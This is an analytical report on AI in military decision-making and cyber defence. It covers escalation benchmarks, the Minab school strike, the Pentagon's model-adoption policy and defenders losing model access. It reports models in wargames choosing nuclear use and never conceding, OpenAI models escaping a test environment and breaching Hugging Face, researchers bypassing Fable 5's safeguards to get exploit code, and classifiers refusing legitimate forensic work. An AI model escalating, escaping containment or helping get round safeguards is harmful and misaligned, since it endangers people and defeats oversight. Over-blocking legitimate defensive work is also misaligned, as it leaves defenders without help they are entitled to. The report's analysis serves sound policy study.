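*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 66,473 questions, made by putting different countries into 400 scenarios written for the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, now typical of the models a defender two years behind would use, recommended escalation significantly less often than Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B also chose force much more often than the 70-billion-parameter version, so an army that shrinks a model to fit its hardware may change what the model recommends as well as how well it performs. The models recommended force more often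 to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

Newer models have not proved more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The table's win counts exclude three games in which a model played itself.

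| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of the three models, won the most games overall. But winning is a poor measure of judgement here, because Sonnet 4 threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64 per cent of its games. No model chose any of the eight available actions that involved conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to back down only a quarter of the time.

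GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline, which its opponents exploited, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. But the effect also appears in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where all 80 games with a known end date ended in war, compared with 65 per cent of games in the basic version. GPT-5 had the highest rate of war of the four models there, at 96 per cent of its games. A staff that tested a model only in open-ended exercises could therefore misjudge how it would advise them under an ultimatum.

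Better reasoning does not seem to keep models from making catastrophic choices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study of 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce such choices.

The largest test of consistency is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models answered 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy five times each. On questions about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and almost all of these were threats. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of these prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who put the same question to the same model could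 therefore bring their commander opposite advice.

Consistent models are not always restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. Jensen and colleagues also found no link between a model's country of origin and its aggressiveness. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least.

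Early results in this field can mislead policymakers. In May 2026, before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time in a follow-up study. In the nuclear benchmark published in August, every model, including DeepSeek, recommended using them less than 2 per cent of the time. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, but a government that chose its models based on the May figure would have relied on a result that did not hold in August.

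Newer models seem to write more complete analyses, but the published tests do not show that they give better advice about using force. Advice in a real crisis also differs from advice in a game. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about the risk of global war as the 2026 Iran conflict unfolded and found that they did not default to alarmism. Nobody can yet say whether the models' estimates were right.

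### Maven in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). At least 123 of the dead were children.

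Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, gives the fullest account of the causes of the strike on an Iranian school. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, but its headline goes too far by blaming AI alone.

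凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on US press coverage, says American analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to the report, analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. It also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

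In March, the Pentagon began investigating the strike on the school in Iran. It had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

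This evidence is of little use for judging the quality of any AI model. A better language model could not have read a note in a database it wasn't connected to. It might have spotted the football pitch if someone had given it recent images and told it to look for signs of civilian use, but an older model might well have too. The press accounts describe a missing check and a misunderstanding about who was responsible for it. But until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders can't rule out that Maven's software also misread something.

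Speed made the missing check more dangerous. Suppose that one target record in 1,000 is out of date in a way that would put civilians at risk. A force that strikes 10 targets then has a 1 per cent chance of hitting at least one such site, but one that strikes 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A short check was feasible even at Maven's pace. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would have taken 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift each. The full analysis that Maven replaced took hours per target. At four hours each, 1,000 targets would need 500 shifts, which shows why commanders were tempted to rely on the software.

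A more capable model could make this temptation worse, since staff who rarely see a system fail have less reason to check it.

### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for fielding the latest models within 30 days of their public release, to avoid the delays that leave other institutions behind the frontier. If a better model came out every three months and the Pentagon always adopted it a month after its release, its staff would be one to four months behind the public frontier, compared with one to two years for the laboratory described earlier.

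This could be an advantage where an opponent is also improving, as in planning against an enemy. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 in mission analysis suggests that even a model a few months old can miss things. The case against a single deadline is that it leaves little time for testing, many military networks cannot take new models quickly, and staff need time to learn where a model fails.

Running the tests can be quick. The nuclear benchmark required 47,570 answers from each model, which a system handling 100 at a time would finish in under three hours at 20 seconds an answer. Judging whether the answers are acceptable takes much longer, because most crisis questions have no agreed answer and few tests compare models with human staff. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a planning team needs a week or more to write one mission analysis. A human comparison for their ten crises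 would therefore take at least ten team-weeks, which fits into 30 days only if several teams work at once.

The tests also have gaps. Evaluations of military planning tools mainly measure tactical success, according to *WARBENCH*, but a commander also has to know whether a plan is lawful. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 questions based on the law of war and related military rules, but a model that knows the rules may still fail to apply them in a long plan. CSIS calls benchmarking in defence "thin" and wants every AI system that supports military or crisis decisions to pass tests specific to that work before deployment. Jensen and colleagues would also test each complete system, because its instructions, documents and tools can change a model's behaviour.

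A new model can be less usable than the one it replaces. In the mission-analysis test, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of 50 analyses, including all five for one crisis. On the rest, it did about as well as Claude Opus 5. A military contract might remove such a filter, but a staff that switched models a week before a war could discover the problem when it most needed the analyses.

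Closed networks add a practical obstacle, and in wartime an enemy may also destroy a supplier's data centre or cut the link to it. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore want models that run on the soldier's own machine, which limits the models' size. Grogan (2026), writing just after the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments should hold the weights of open models themselves, so that no supplier can withdraw them. Both approaches could leave a force with less capable models than the best public ones, so a 30-day rule will be easiest to meet on office networks, where staff mostly draft and summarise.

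Officers also learn over time when to doubt a model, and a replacement may fail in different ways. A staff can reduce this risk by running both models on past cases, including some with deadlines, and comparing their answers before relying on the new one. A few days of this may be enough for summarising documents. For targeting, the staff would also need to test what happens when a record is out of date, and make a specific person responsible for noticing.

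## What happens when a defender loses access to the best model

A defender who pays for the best model can still lose it. In June 2026 a US government order took two Anthropic models away from every customer within hours. In July a company investigating a break-in found that the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the evidence. From the end of February to October, the Pentagon worked to remove Claude from systems it was using in a war. These cases suggest that a model the defender controls may be worth more than a better one that someone else can switch off.

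### The argument for a model nobody can withdraw

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, make this argument on behalf of countries without a frontier developer. Their premise is that frontier models already matter to attackers in cyber conflict and may soon matter to defenders. They call the danger "prospective rather than immediate" because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

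They also assume that the state where a model's developer is based can cut off foreign users in days. But attackers keep nearly the same abilities whatever that state decides, because they can download open-weight models and strip out the safeguards, or misuse closed models through ordinary accounts. A country could therefore lose the best models for its own defence and still be attacked with models nearly as good.

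Almost no country can afford to solve this by building its own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend will pass $1 billion by 2027. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

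Better algorithms alone, however, halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so after two years reaching that level takes an eighth as much. A determined state can therefore always build last year's model or run one that someone else has published. Woodward and Rogoyski describe such a model as "a floor, not parity". They think it is good enough for sorting logs, writing detection rules, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. The last of these is doubtful, because Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce few of the published Firefox flaws.

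Organisations should use at least two independent AI suppliers, preferably in different countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They should store its weights themselves and have enough machines to run it, because a government can close a download site as easily as an online service. They should also practise switching over, and ask suppliers for notice before withdrawing access. Governments should negotiate published criteria for restrictions and exemptions for allies.

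They roughly estimate that a national set of machines for running such models would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. They would still put basic security first, because a pound spent on it almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models.

Promises of access may not satisfy allies, and satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

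### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a 12 June order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

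| Date | Access |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Both models released |
| 12 June | Both withdrawn worldwide |
| 26 June | Government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 available worldwide again |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept nothing from attackers that they could not get from other models.

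Nobody has published a measurement of the harm to defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, so buying the same model from two platforms gave no protection.

The withdrawal probably did little harm to security. The models had been out for three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most defenders went back to what they had been using on 8 June. Experts Axios interviewed at the time thought existing tools were good enough for most companies. An order covering a model that defenders had relied on for a year would have been a harder test.

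Some loss of access continued after the order ended. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so for some defensive work its customers are in effect using the older model.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use this power again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in export controls. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A developer could also go out of business, because the leading laboratories depend on investors and lenders who may lose confidence.

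### Hugging Face and the blocked logs

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test escaped their test environment and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they first tried frontier models through commercial services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

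Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the login details it contained, never left the company. AISI measured GLM-5.2 as four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, but a better model is no use for a task it blocks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that the company tried American models first and had not set out to use a Chinese one.

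This is the strongest of the three cases for owning a model, but Hugging Face did not compare GLM-5.2's analysis with a frontier model's, and it had hardware and staff that most victims lack. Nobody has tested whether a much smaller model could analyze the same log well enough. A small open-weight model did far worse than a large one on the intrusion logs from Splunk's competition, so a small fallback might not be enough.

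Hugging Face advises defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. It says it is not arguing against safeguards. Vetted access through Anthropic's programme for defenders could also have helped, since a company already enrolled might avoid the block. A company that applied after finding an intruder could wait two days for a decision, which is longer than Hugging Face's whole analysis took.

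### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official says that the limits left a large grey area and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Dario Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

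At the end of February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and President Trump gave the armed forces six months to phase out Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users takes much longer. In March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then used in Iran operations (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

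On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put replacement AI on classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic, having moved the Maven targeting system months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the ban that month (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The South Korean site iNews24 relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of so many systems.

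No published study shows whether operations got better or worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was defending his own decision when he told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the twelvefold difference reflects the harness more than the model. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they link to date from March.

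The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, whereas Fable 5's customers had no notice. The Pentagon also did not switch to a model of its own. Michael concluded that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the model might fall behind. That supports using several suppliers more than it supports Grogan's proposal that governments hold the weights themselves. Grogan's claim that open models had already matched commercial ones on most tasks is harder to accept for cyber defence, where AISI still measured a gap of months.

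### The case for controlled access

The control that worries these customers also makes a strong model safer to offer. A developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do so once the weights are public. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing it, gave selected security partners access in the meantime, and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards.

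Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of an attack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who finds a small gap usually reaches only harmless behaviour. An investigator's attack logs look much like the material the classifiers are meant to stop, so the refusals Hugging Face met resulted from this design. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse.

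Anthropic objected to the June order, but it says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The case for restricting access is strong for abilities that no open-weight model has, because the restriction gives defenders time to prepare. Once an open-weight model has caught up, the restriction mostly burdens defenders who obey the rules. By July it was already hard to justify for reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 could do. Woodward and Rogoyski do not want producing states to give up control either. They ask these states to preserve access for allied cyber agencies, operators of critical systems and incident responders when restricting everyone else. That might have spared defenders most of the trouble in June and July.

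### Objections to relying on open weights

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and many Western institutions may not use them. In July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, urged the US government to distinguish services run by foreign companies from published weights that users run locally. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same distinction. Running a model locally keeps the data in-house but does not reveal everything the developer trained into it, so users still have to test it.

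The US government may restrict Chinese open-weight models. After reports that it was considering this, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mozilla and others argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with open-weight developers, were making the opposite case in Washington that week. If the government did restrict Chinese models, an American ally's access to both its main model and its fallback could depend on US decisions.

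Another objection is the cost of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. A cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A ministry could afford that but a clinic could not, though several clinics could share the machines.

Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards against misuse. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This gives developers a reason to hesitate before publishing weights, but a hospital that downloads weights already available to everyone does not give attackers any new capability.

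Finally, the supply of new weights may end. China could forbid its companies to publish future models, for example if attackers used them against Chinese targets. A defender's stored weights would keep working but would fall further behind newer models.

### The price in months of lag

The table shows how far behind the frontier each fallback leaves a defender in December 2026. The last row adds a year to the gap in the first row, assuming the frontier keeps moving.

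| Fallback | Lag in general ability | Lag in cyber skills |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, which is Chinese | 3 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Best American open-weight model | 6 months | Not measured |
| Model that fits on a consumer graphics card | Up to a year | Not measured |
| Best open-weight model, one year after releases stop | 15 months | 16 to 19 months |

A defender has this full disadvantage only if it uses the fallback all the time. If it uses the best model all year except for 19 days, the length of the June withdrawal, and uses a model six months behind on those days, its average lag over the year is nine or ten days.

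Whether a defender should rely on its own model alone is a harder question. Let a day with the best model be worth 1 and a day with the defender's own model be worth *v*. If the best model is unavailable on a share *p* of days, and the defender has nothing else on those days, its own model is the better choice only when

*v* > 1 − *p*

If a defender loses access to the best model for 19 days in a year, *p* is about 5 per cent, so the defender's own model would have to be at least 95 per cent as useful as the best one. That is a demanding test for a model six months behind. But withdrawals may come in a crisis, when the model matters most. If each of the 19 days counted ten times as much as an ordinary day, 65 per cent would be enough. For a task that the supplier always blocks, *p* is 1, and any model that can do the work at all is more useful than the supplier's.

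For most defenders, this favours using the best model and keeping a fallback, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, over giving up the best model. The fallback has to be ready in advance, because an organisation that needs six months to approve a model would face a gap nearly ten times as long as the June withdrawal if it started only after losing its main one.
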